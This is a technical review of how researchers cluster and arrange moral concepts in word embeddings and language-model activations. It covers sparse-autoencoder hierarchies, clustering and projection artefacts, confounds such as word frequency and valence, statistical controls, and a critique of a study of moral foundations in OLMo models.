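Finding features is one thing and arranging them from general to specific is another. Grandien and colleagues set out what a good arrangement would require, partly from older research on taxonomies. They allow a feature to have several parents, so the result is a network rather than a strict tree. Here are their requirements, with "dishonesty" as the parent and "lying" and "fraud" as its children:

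| Requirement | Moral example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each feature stands for | How similar a feature's inputs are to one another (a rough substitute) |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Lying" is more specific than "dishonesty" | Whether the child's inputs are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | "Lying" and "fraud" are related | Cosine between the average embeddings of their top inputs |
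| Activation implication | When "lying" is active, so is "dishonesty" | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | "Dishonesty" is usually at least as strong as "lying" | How often this holds when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | "Dishonesty" usually comes with a specific kind of it | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Stronger "lying" or "fraud" goes with stronger "dishonesty" | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

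The requirements about activation are hard to meet because of feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose all dishonest acts share the activation component (1, 0) and lying adds (0, 1), so a sentence about a lie has the activation (1, 1). With one feature for each component, the autoencoder needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. But if the "lying" feature points along (1, 1), it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally accurate and the sparsity penalty is lower. In a TopK autoencoder, this also leaves room for another active feature.

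So training rewards the autoencoder for switching "dishonesty" off when the text is about lying. The feature would still respond to fraud and to cheating in exams, so a researcher who read its top examples might never notice that lies were missing. A hierarchy based on which features are active together would not place lying under dishonesty. Removing the "dishonesty" feature to test its effect on the model's judgments would leave those about lies largely unchanged. Grandien's team also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger.

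They tested six kinds of sparse autoencoder, using only embeddings of captioned web images from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. For most of the autoencoders, they built the hierarchy after training by linking a child to a parent if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's cases, weighted by how strongly the child was active. This rule guarantees a high score for activation implication, so the other measures are more informative.

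In the CLIP tests, about a third of the 6,144 features of an ordinary TopK autoencoder fit into the hierarchy. Children were generally more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and an active parent often had no active child. Most methods produced little beyond two levels, except for a design that learns to rebuild the same input with several different numbers of active features. It placed 3,341 features, 1,147 of them on the third level or below, but only the top two levels clearly differed in abstractness. Soft absorption affected every method to some extent.

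The H-SAE design had a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each. Parents and children were reliably active together, as intended, but the design scored close to zero on hierarchical abstractness, where chance would give 0.5, and many of the children had no discernible meaning. Both a network with a built-in tree and a clustering algorithm will produce a tree, which may be meaningless. The measure is unlikely to be at fault for the low score, because 94% of the links in ImageNet, a large image collection with a hand-made hierarchy, passed the same test.

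The better examples also show how loosely the study uses the word "hierarchy". One feature for birds led to chickens and from there to roosters, hens and eggs, but an egg is not a kind of chicken. Grandien and colleagues deliberately include such relations, and give "tennis racket" under "tennis" as an example. By that standard, "prison" could fall under "justice" and "wedding" under "loyalty". A topic model might group them this way, but these are not is-a relations.

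The sizes of the hierarchies hardly changed across three random starts. That is mildly reassuring, but two hierarchies can have the same number of features and links but different features, or the same features in different places.

These experiments did not use moral text. The researchers suggest trying other kinds of data next, but the measure of abstractness would need particular care there. The measure treats a feature as specific if its inputs resemble one another, which works well enough for photographs of hens. With text, a broad feature for "virtue" active mostly in obituaries could look more specific than a feature for "honesty" active in sermons, court reports and football commentary.

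## How clustering and projection can produce false structure

Most maps and trees of moral words come from a few general-purpose algorithms that return groups, axes or branches even for random vectors. A sensible-looking result is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with results from random vectors. Even when the structure is real, it may not be moral. Embeddings also reflect how common a word is and how positive its connotations are, and an algorithm can sort moral words by either. Good checks exist for most of these errors, but no single check catches them all.

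### How the algorithms work

In k-means, the researcher first chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each word to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until no word changes group.

Ward's method, a common form of hierarchical clustering, starts with every word in a group of its own and keeps merging the two groups that are cheapest to join. The cost of a merge is the increase in the words' squared distances from the centres of their groups:

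cost = d² × (n₁ × n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and d is the distance between their centres. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, and the method has no rule for rejecting a merge, so fifty words always end up in a single tree after 49 merges.

The formula also exaggerates the separation between groups at the top of the tree. It gives a value of 0.5 for merging two single words at a distance of 1, but 12.5 for merging two groups of 25 whose centres are equally far apart. Diagrams usually draw merges with larger values higher up, so the last few can look like deep divisions partly because the groups are large.

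Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers usually keep two or three of these directions and name them. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) point out in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* that this assumes large variation is meaningful.

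Multidimensional scaling places items on a map so that the distances between them match a table of distances as closely as possible. Often no flat map can match the table exactly. Four words that are all equally far apart fit the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on paper the best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. The map then shows two pairs of opposites, even though every pair of words is equally far apart. When a study reports that values form a circle, the shape may be partly a result of this kind of distortion.

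t-SNE and UMAP, the most popular methods for drawing maps of embeddings, try to keep each word near its original neighbours.

| Method | Preserves | Discards | Returns when there is no structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Closeness to the centre of a group | Relations between groups | As many groups as the researcher requested |
| Ward's method | The order of the cheapest merges | Overlaps and circles | A complete tree |
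| PCA | The directions of greatest variation | All smaller directions | Axes ranked by chance |
| Multidimensional scaling | Distances, as far as they fit | Whatever needs more dimensions | A rounded cloud or ring |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Near neighbours | How far apart the groups are | A blob or, sometimes, clear clusters |

Some algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, form clusters only where points are unusually dense and leave the rest ungrouped as noise. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, ran HDBSCAN on 20,000 words each from word2vec and GloVe, another early method based on co-occurrence. HDBSCAN put only about 5% of the words in clusters. Most of the clusters were lists from recurring kinds of text, such as surnames, decimal numbers, and cities from news datelines, and none grouped words for emotions, animals, or family members.

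The cluster closest to a moral group contained evaluative adjectives and abstract nouns, and it appeared in a version of GloVe that Quigley trained on Wikipedia. The results also depend on the settings, as raising the minimum cluster size from 50 to 100 removed every cluster from the original GloVe sample. Still, if dense clusters are this rare, a k-means group of moral words is probably just part of a continuous cloud of points.

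### When distances form a tree

In a tree, the distance between two words is the height at which their branches join. Among any three words, two join first, and the third then joins both at the same height. The two largest of the three distances must therefore be equal.

Suppose the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is 0.30 between "kindness" and "compassion", 0.31 between "kindness" and "mercy", and 0.32 between "compassion" and "mercy". The two largest distances differ by only 0.01, so the triple nearly passes the test. But the two smallest also differ by only 0.01, so the three words are almost equally far apart and the data barely favour any pair over the others.

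A clustering algorithm still has to merge one pair first, and here it merges "kindness" and "compassion". If a slightly different corpus changed their distance to 0.31 and the distance between "kindness" and "mercy" to 0.30, it would merge "kindness" and "mercy" first. With independent random errors of about 0.02 in each distance, the two distances would swap order about 36% of the time. If "kindness" and "compassion" had been only 0.10 apart, errors of that size would almost never change the result.

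A looser test allows branches of different lengths. Four words can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split has a total, which is the sum of the distances within its two pairs. In a tree, the two largest totals are equal. Quigley measured the gap between the two largest totals in 50,000 random sets of four words, then halved the biggest gap and divided it by the largest distance between any two words in the sample. A perfect tree scores 0 on this measure.

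GloVe scored 0.095 and word2vec scored 0.086, where a lower score means a more tree-like structure. Random points with the same average, spread and correlations between coordinates scored 0.107 and 0.100, so neither embedding was clearly more tree-like than chance. Before Quigley scaled the vectors to equal length, GloVe had looked much more tree-like, scoring 0.047 against 0.097 for random points. But models he trained on randomly shuffled text showed the same effect, so word frequency and vector length are enough to produce it.

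This does not rule out smaller trees. Quigley sampled words of every kind, and a score based on the largest gap can miss a clear tree within one group of words, such as the WordNet nouns that Nava and Wyart studied. The scores also fell slightly on the tree-like side in nearly every test of models trained on normal text, so a larger sample might reveal a weak effect. But there is little support for assuming that moral words form a tree because embeddings in general do.

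### Maps that exaggerate groups

For each word i, t-SNE turns distances into the probability that another word j is its neighbour:

P(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2s²) / (the sum of exp(−d(i, k)² / 2s²) over every other word k)

It adjusts s for each word so that the effective number of neighbours matches a setting called perplexity. It then computes similar probabilities from positions on a flat map and moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can.

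Adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's similarity formula by the same factor, so the similarities don't change. For example, if the squared distance from "kindness" is 1 to "compassion" and 4 to "cruelty", "compassion" is half as far away as "cruelty". Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the actual distances 10.05 and 10.20, which are nearly equal, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same map.

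Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a map with perfectly separate clusters can come from data with almost no separation. They also changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1%, and t-SNE drew very different maps depending on the exact changes. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so this is a practical concern for embeddings.

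In a further test, the researchers altered a dataset of 2,638 biological cells to make its clusters much weaker. The t-SNE map looked almost the same. Ward's trees kept the same order of merges, but the merge heights showed that the groups had become much less distinct. A tree that shows its merge heights can therefore be more informative than a map, despite the other problems with trees.

Projection can also hide clusters that exist. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples in which t-SNE did this, and improving t-SNE's own measure of fit sometimes made the picture worse. Bergam and colleagues hid two clusters of 200 or so points by adding a single point at the average of the data. In 2,000 dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, which crowded around it on the map. With language model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles,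 Bergam and colleagues had to add about 220 points to halve the score for how well the map separated the five news topics. A general word such as "moral" might act as a central point in a list of virtues and vices.

UMAP links each point to its neighbours, then arranges the resulting network on a map. In the tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP was also highly unstable when distances between points were nearly equal, though adding a single point disrupted the map less. Ning and colleagues ran UMAP six times on activations from a LLaMA model. The main pattern appeared each time, but in three runs a few outliers squeezed the other points into a smaller area.

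*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) shows why repeating one method is not enough. Luisto subtracted the vectors of words in synonym and antonym pairs, mapped the differences with UMAP, and found a swirl. It appeared in five embedding models and under many UMAP settings, but vanished when he switched to cosine distance and generally did not appear with PCA or t-SNE. Luisto argues that the swirl reflects something real, and its presence in such different models supports him. But nobody has explained what it means, and a map of moral concepts that depended on the method in the same way would be hard to interpret.

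### What else the vectors contain

A clustering algorithm can work correctly but find something other than moral structure. One common cause is a direction that all the vectors share. Suppose two words are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but the similarity comes entirely from the first coordinate. Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average also matters for questionnaire items, because they share much of their wording.

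The size of the problem varies widely between models. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found an average cosine of 0.32 between input vectors in RoBERTa-large and 0.12 in T5-large. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states for ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Averaging the model's outputs across each sentence instead reduced this to 0.45. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent models and found that the spread of directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as uneven as in the next worst model.

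Differences in text length can also produce false clusters. Averaging the vectors of many words cancels out their individual differences but keeps the direction they share, so longer texts look more alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves this for a simple model of activations. In that model, if two single words have a typical cosine of 0.5, two ten-word texts have one of about 0.91. A cluster of long moral dilemmas and another of short maxims might therefore differ mainly in length.

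A word's position in the input can also affect its vector. Ning's team found that GPT-2 and LLaMA give the first token unusually long vectors in their middle layers. Researchers who feed in one moral word at a time may be clustering these long vectors. Scaling the vectors to equal length helps, but placing the words inside sentences is probably safer.

Word frequency is a serious problem in older embeddings. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but made its contexts meaningless. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, frequent words still had similar vectors, and the first two principal components closely followed frequency. The link between frequency and similarity appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

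They also removed sentences containing "he" from the normal text. When "he" became rare enough, GloVe placed "war" and "battle" closer to the female end of a gender scale than "hostess". A moral scale between a common word such as "good" and a rarer one such as "wicked" could shift the same way. A score based directly on co-occurrence, such as PMI, may be safer. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found no clear link between word frequency and a PMI score on shuffled text.

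Valence is the hardest thing to separate out when working with moral words. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* placed 301 everyday words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and ran PCA on the results. The first component ran from bad to good in three sizes of Gemma 3. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. Human ratings of the words gave the same first component, so this axis is a real feature of how people use language, but it applies to weather and food as well as to conduct.

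Other recent results suggest that valence is easy to find. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) recovered it as the first component of nine short emotional stories and their paraphrases. The axis closely matched human ratings in seven of the 14 models tested, though not in three small, older ones. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applied multidimensional scaling to emotions and found that the map matched ratings of pleasantness and arousal in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. A good–bad split is therefore the least surprising result to get from a list that contains both virtues and vices.

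Opposites complicate this because cosine similarity often fails to separate them. Luisto found that the cosines of antonym pairs were distributed much like those of synonym pairs, both in older embeddings and in OpenAI's. Shared contexts make the embeddings of "kind" and "cruel" more similar, while their opposite valence makes them less similar. Small choices could therefore decide whether a tree splits first by foundation or by virtue and vice.

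The vectors may still contain the distinction that cosine misses. Luisto trained a small neural network on labelled pairs, and with embeddings from OpenAI's larger model it correctly distinguished synonyms from antonyms about 85% of the time, even for words it had not seen in training. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) also found that distances between sentence embeddings did not predict how well the embeddings performed on various tasks. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

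"Right", "just" and "fair" each have several meanings, and a fixed embedding combines them in one vector. Suppose the moral sense of "fair" points along (1, 0) and its other senses along (0, 1). If 30% of its uses are moral, its vector might be (0.3, 0.7), with a cosine of only 0.39 to a purely moral word at (1, 0). There is little direct evidence on such words. The closest is from *Value Entanglement*, which suggests that the many uses of "good" may partly explain why models confuse moral goodness with other kinds.

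That study also compared how people and models rate morality and grammar, using descriptions of 17 actions, each written with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. For these models, at least, the overlap between good conduct and good grammar looks like an error. The closed models tested did not mix morality with grammar, although in several of them an action's morality affected estimates of what an object was worth.

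Words can also be close in an embedding because they are spelled alike. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) reports that the fifth-nearest neighbour of "fairness" in a GPT-4 embedding was "farness".

Finally, the choice of words affects which structure appears. Suppose virtues lie at +1 and vices at −1 on one axis, while public and private qualities lie at +0.8 and −0.8 on another. With equal numbers of virtues and vices, the variance along the good–bad axis is 1. If only a tenth of the words are vices, it drops to 0.36. The public–private axis, with an even split in both lists, has a variance of 0.64, so PCA would put good–bad first for the balanced list and second for the unbalanced one, even though the model is the same.

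Technical rules also change the word list. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* dropped 59 of its original 360 words because the models split them into several tokens. A study of moral terms that used this rule would probably lose some of the rarer virtues and vices.

### Scores for groups and trees

The silhouette score measures how separate the groups are. For each word, a is its average distance to the other words in its group, and b is its average distance to the words in the nearest other group:

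silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average silhouette over all words is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that barely separate. A low average can show that k-means has divided a high-dimensional cloud that has no real groups. It is much less useful when words vary smoothly along a scale. If moral violations were spread evenly from harmless to very harmful and k-means cut them in half, the average silhouette would be about 0.63, even though there is no gap at the cut. The score also has to be calculated from the original vectors, because t-SNE may have created the separation seen on a map.

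Adjusted mutual information measures the agreement between two groupings, such as a model's clusters and the moral foundations. Unadjusted mutual information measures how well a word's cluster predicts its foundation, so it rises as the clusters get smaller. If every word has its own cluster, the score is perfect but meaningless. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected between random groupings with the same group sizes, so one-word clusters score 0. It does not show why two groupings agree, and both might simply follow valence.

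Cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree fits the distances it was built from. The researcher correlates the distance between each pair of words with the height at which the tree joins them. A low value means the tree has badly distorted the distances, as it would if the points lay on a circle. A high value can still be misleading. For "kindness", "compassion" and "mercy", a common method joins the first pair at 0.30 and adds "mercy" at 0.315, the average of its two distances. The correlation is 0.87 even though tiny errors in the distances could change the tree, because correlation does not depend on how small the differences are.

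### Repeating the analysis and scrambling the data

Resampling identifies results that depend on a few documents or words. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained four kinds of embedding 50 times on each of several collections, including court opinions, news articles and Reddit posts. In some runs they kept the documents fixed or changed only their order. In others they drew a new sample each time, so some documents appeared twice and others not at all.

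New samples made the similarities less stable for all four methods. In one set of court opinions, the nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" began with "viability", "pregnancies" and "abortion" in one run, and with "trimester", "surgery" and "incarceration" in another. No word appeared in the top ten of all seven runs that Antoniak and Mimno printed. Some pairs of lists for the same word shared no words. They recommend averaging over many samples, which gave reliable results in every case they tested.

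These collections were small, and embeddings from very large ones should vary less. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) found that embeddings look more stable when their training samples share more documents, so comparisons between collections also need care. Few researchers can retrain a large language model 50 times, but they can vary the sentences around each moral word, drop a fifth of the words at random, and count how often each branch of the hierarchy reappears.

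A permutation test shows whether a structure matches its labels better than chance. The researcher keeps the vectors fixed, shuffles the words among them, and recomputes the score thousands of times. *Context Is King* (2026) did this 2,000 times for each arrangement it tested. The shuffling preserved the shared direction and all the angles but broke the link between vectors and concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, giving test words the wrong parent cut a method's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.018 in Llama 3.2 3B, so its success depended on the right parents.

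The test can also overturn a result. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examined models of images and text in which longer vectors seemed to mark more specific concepts. Specific prompts may have longer vectors on average, whichever broader concept they are paired with. Compared with shuffled pairings, none of the released models showed a detectable hierarchy on a standard set of image categories. Moral word lists may also be too short for the test. Four words can form two pairs in only three ways, so a random pairing would match perfectly one time in three. And if all the words for one moral foundation are rare, shuffling labels across the whole list won't expose frequency as the cause of a cluster. The researcher has to shuffle labels among words of similar frequency.

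Training an embedding on shuffled text tests directly for frequency effects, because any structure that remains cannot come from context. Quigley used this check to show that some structure is real. In the original word2vec and GloVe vectors, neighbouring words spread out in an estimated 26 to 27 directions, compared with 61 to 71 in matching random clouds. Models he trained on Wikipedia showed a similar gap, and at most 13% of it remained after shuffling. The gap therefore comes mostly from co-occurrence, but it could reflect either concepts or genres.

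Shuffling and retraining is impractical for the largest language models, but an untrained copy of the same model is a substitute that takes little compute. It can reveal structure that comes from the model's design or from the input words alone. *SAEBench* (2025) found that probes reached 94% accuracy on the activations of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and 84% on a copy with random weights. Without the comparison, a reader might credit training with the whole 94%. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) often found similar scores for sparse autoencoder features in trained and random Pythia models of many sizes, so the high scores in a random GPT-2 are not unique to that model.

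Control tasks detect memorisation by training a probe on random labels. But a probe that passes this test could still rely on valence instead of moral content, because random labels are unrelated to both.

Matched non-moral word lists are the most direct check on valence. The researcher pairs each moral word with a non-moral word of the same part of speech that is about as common, pleasant and ambiguous. "Kindness" might be paired with "sunshine", and "cruelty" with "disease". If the non-moral words divide just as sharply into good and bad, valence alone could explain the main split in the moral tree. Evidence of a moral grouping would then have to come from finer comparisons, such as whether "cruelty" is closer to "betrayal" than to "disease". Those two moral words might still be close only because cruelty and betrayal are both things people do, so the list should also include unpleasant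 actions that are not wrong, such as stumbling or sneezing.

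## Studies that cluster moral words and texts without labels

Researchers have clustered moral language for about a decade and have rarely found the moral foundations without supplying them first. The clusters tend to follow topic, style or valence. They have repeatedly found a link between loyalty and authority, but it also appears in plain word counts. In the most detailed study, from August 2026, probes detected moral content almost perfectly in a model's activations, but clusters of those activations barely matched the foundations.

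### Early studies

Kaur and Sasahara (2016), in *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations*, used about 218,000 tweets containing "immoral" or "immorality". They counted how often words co-occurred, converted the counts to PMI scores and compressed the result to 100 dimensions. For each moral foundation, they added up the vectors of the words that the first Moral Foundations Dictionary lists as violations.

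The loyalty and authority vectors had a cosine of 0.60, but care and fairness, which the theory also groups together, had a cosine of only 0.11. On average, foundations in the same larger group had a cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for foundations in different groups. Without the loyalty-authority pair, the same-group average drops to 0.14. Part of that pair's similarity comes from the dictionary, which lists words such as "treasonous" under both foundations, so the vectors for those words are included in both sums.

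Kaur and Sasahara also took the 100 words closest to each foundation's vector and ran PCA on them. The first axis separated purity from the other foundations, and the second had care and fairness at opposite ends. Selecting words for their closeness to the five foundation vectors weakens this result as evidence for the foundations. News events also affected the word lists. "Kashmir" counted as a care word, probably because people were tweeting about violence there.

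Priniski, Mokhberian and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Moral Valence of Tweets Following the Killing of George Floyd*, ran k-means on 30,223 tweets from the Los Angeles area about Black Lives Matter and related slogans. Each tweet had ten scores based on the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, so the foundations were already the axes of the space. The researchers chose four clusters partly because the clusters' foundation scores clearly differed. Two clusters leaned towards virtue and two towards vice, but their distinctive words were still mostly places, slogans and hashtags, such as "Hollywood", "support" and "blackouttuesday".

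Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, reported that GPT-3.5's sentence embeddings divide into a fair part and an unfair part. Fitz built a fairness axis from contrasting phrases such as "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful", then divided the axis into overlapping slices, clustered the sentences within each slice, and linked clusters that shared a sentence.

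Clusters at opposite ends of the axis can't share a sentence, so this method will tend to separate fair from unfair whatever the shape of the embeddings. People's judgments of the sentences followed much the same pattern, which is decent evidence that the axis tracks fairness, but not that fair and unfair sentences form two separate groups. A graph drawn along a random axis would have been a useful control.

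*Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) made a cleaner comparison, using three versions of a sentence embedding model called SimCSE. The first was the standard model, the second had extra training on unlabelled tweets, and the third was trained on tweets that people had labelled with moral foundations. This labelled training moved tweets with the same labels closer together and tweets with different labels further apart. Only the third version showed moral clusters on UMAP maps. The clusters also appeared for tweets held back from training, so the model had not just memorised its examples.

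The researchers then ran k-means on the words in version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, asking for ten clusters to match its ten lists of virtues and vices. They measured purity, the share of words that belong to the most common list in their cluster:

| Version of the model | Purity | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Extra training without labels | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Extra training with labels | 0.71 | 0.14 |

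The standard model's 0.56 suggests that its embeddings contain some of the distinctions between the lists. But the dictionary's developers used another embedding to find many of these words, which inflates the agreement. Purity is also not corrected for chance. When the number of clusters was free to vary, the standard model's silhouette score was highest with two clusters. Park and colleagues connect this result to earlier findings of a split between dos and don'ts.

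Topics still affected the similarities after training with labels. Betrayal and subversion, the vices of loyalty and authority, had an average cosine of 0.51, and tweets about both often contained "Obama" and "protest". Care and purity had an average cosine of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for care and fairness. The researchers traced the link between care and purity to the word "god", particularly in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Someone who looked only at the similarities might have concluded that care and purity were closely related as moral concepts.

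Simple word counts give some of the same results. *MFTCXplain* (2025) grouped moral categories by shared vocabulary, without embeddings, and drew one tree each for English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Loyalty and authority shared more words with each other than with other categories. The trees differed between languages, partly because the texts came from different sources. K-means can be unstable on moral texts. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), some scenarios moved to different clusters when the random seed changed.

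### Near-perfect probes and weak clusters

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, compared probes and clusters on the same activations, which none of the studies above did. It used three models from the research institute Ai2, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 7B are ordinary language models with about 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each token.

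The dataset had 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six foundations (the usual five and liberty). Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one, matched for length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from hand-written examples, and automatic checks removed poor ones. For every layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations across each sentence and trained one probe per foundation, each on 32 pairs.

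In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, and none fell below 87.5% in any layer. Each test used only 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Still, average accuracy clearly rose with training, from 51% (about chance) before training to 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000.

The study then ignored the labels and clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for the moral sentences, using k-means and spectral clustering. It chose the number of clusters, from two to eight, that gave the best silhouette score. Adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the foundations peaked at 0.032 and was near zero in most layers. Silhouette scores were only 0.06 to 0.08, so there may have been no real groups to find.

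Reblitz-Richardson notes that clusters matching the foundations would score close to 1, but a score that high is only possible with about six clusters. With two clusters, a perfect split into three foundations each would score about 0.55 under the usual formula. The observed score of 0.032 is far below this too, so the clusters did not match the individualizing and binding groups either.

A category can be easy to read from activations and still not form a cluster. Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first is 5 for sentences about hospitals and −5 for sentences about elections. The second is 1 for care and −1 for fairness, and each topic has equal numbers of care and fairness sentences. A probe that reads the second coordinate always distinguishes care from fairness. But k-means with two clusters separates hospitals from elections, so each cluster is half care and half fairness.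 This is because k-means minimises squared distances to cluster centres. Splitting by topic puts every sentence 1 away from its centre, while splitting by care and fairness would put every sentence 5 away.

However, the study's comparison between probes and clusters is flawed. Each probe separated one foundation's moral sentences from their neutral partners, but the clusters would have had to separate the foundations from each other, such as care sentences from fairness sentences. The probes' near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that moral content is easy to detect, but not how well these activations distinguish one foundation from another.

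Other evidence suggests that labels help with that task. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on word vectors that recognised individual foundations much better than averaged seed words did, and Park and colleagues got clear clusters once they used labels. So moral foundations are probably easier to decode with labels than to recover by clustering, but how much easier is uncertain in the OLMo models. A single classifier trained on the same activations to choose among all six foundations would settle this.

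### The shared moral component

In the layers of OLMo-2 1B where the probe directions were reliable, the average cosine between two foundations was about 0.26. A simple way to picture this is to split every direction w into a part that all six share and a part of its own:

w = √c × m + √(1 − c) × u

Here m is the shared direction and u is the direction specific to each foundation. All of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the cosine between any two foundations is c. With c = 0.26, each foundation's full direction has a cosine of √0.26, or 0.51, with m, and most of it is separate.

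Reblitz-Richardson calls this arrangement "integration", as opposed to six copies of one moral detector or six unrelated directions. The study also reports that the directions span five dimensions, but six random directions would too.

To check whether any six probes built this way would share a component, the study built six more for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. This is good evidence that the shared component isn't a general artifact of the method, but weaker evidence that it is specifically moral, because care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern, while tense and number have little to do with each other. A fairer comparison would use six concepts from one family, such as six emotions or six kinds of danger.

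Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, as the author acknowledges. The study did not include a control that matched each emotional but non-moral sentence to a neutral one, which could show whether morality or emotion explains the result.

In another control, the study compared all six non-moral concepts with the same set of neutral sentences, instead of comparing each with its own matched set. Their average cosine rose to 0.53, which shows that using one neutral set can easily create a shared component. This weakens the study's attempt to repeat the finding with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists had tested on people, because it also compared all the foundations with one neutral set. The cosines there ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 across layers, but non-moral concepts might have given similar numbers.

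The repeat also made it possible to compare each foundation's direction across two sets of material. A direction that captures care in general should be much the same whichever sentences produce it, but the two care directions had a cosine of only 0.19. The cosine was 0.07 for authority and 0.21 for liberty, which was the highest. Within the original material, the same method gave an average cosine of about 0.41 between different foundations. On average, then, directions for different foundations from the same source were more alike than directions for the same foundation from different sources. With only five vignettes per foundation, random error explains some of this, but much of each direction may reflect the wording and topics of the particular sentences.

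### The care–sanctity pairing

Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the six directions with Ward's method, which gave one tree per layer. The most consistent result was that care and sanctity fell in the same cluster, which happened in 10 of OLMo-2 1B's 16 layers and also in OLMoE. Reblitz-Richardson suggests this is because both foundations concern protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation.

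The cosines themselves do not support an especially close relationship. These are the figures the study gives for three layers of OLMo-2 1B:

| Pair | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Liberty and authority | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Care and fairness | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Care and sanctity | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

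Care and sanctity are below average every time. A clustering algorithm can still put them together, because once liberty, loyalty and authority have merged, only care, fairness and sanctity are left. Two foundations that are far from everything may then end up on the same branch. It is also not very surprising that they share a branch in ten of the 16 layers. If each tree has two main branches of three foundations, any given pair will share a branch 40% of the time by chance. Care and sanctity were the most frequent of 15 pairs, and the 16 trees are not independent, because neighbouring layers usually have similar activations.

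The links among liberty, loyalty and authority are stronger. Liberty and authority often conflict as moral values, so they are probably close because they share a subject: sentences about oppression and disobedience both tend to mention rulers, laws and orders. Loyalty and authority are close here, as they were in the tweets, the word counts and people's judgments. Their link is therefore the best candidate for a stable relation in this literature, but in text, the shared topic of politics could produce it even without a link in moral psychology.

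### A test that could not succeed

The study found no sign of the individualizing/binding split. The average cosine in layer 7 was 0.265 between foundations in the same group and 0.260 between foundations in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether such a gap is larger than expected by chance by comparing it with the gap for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three.

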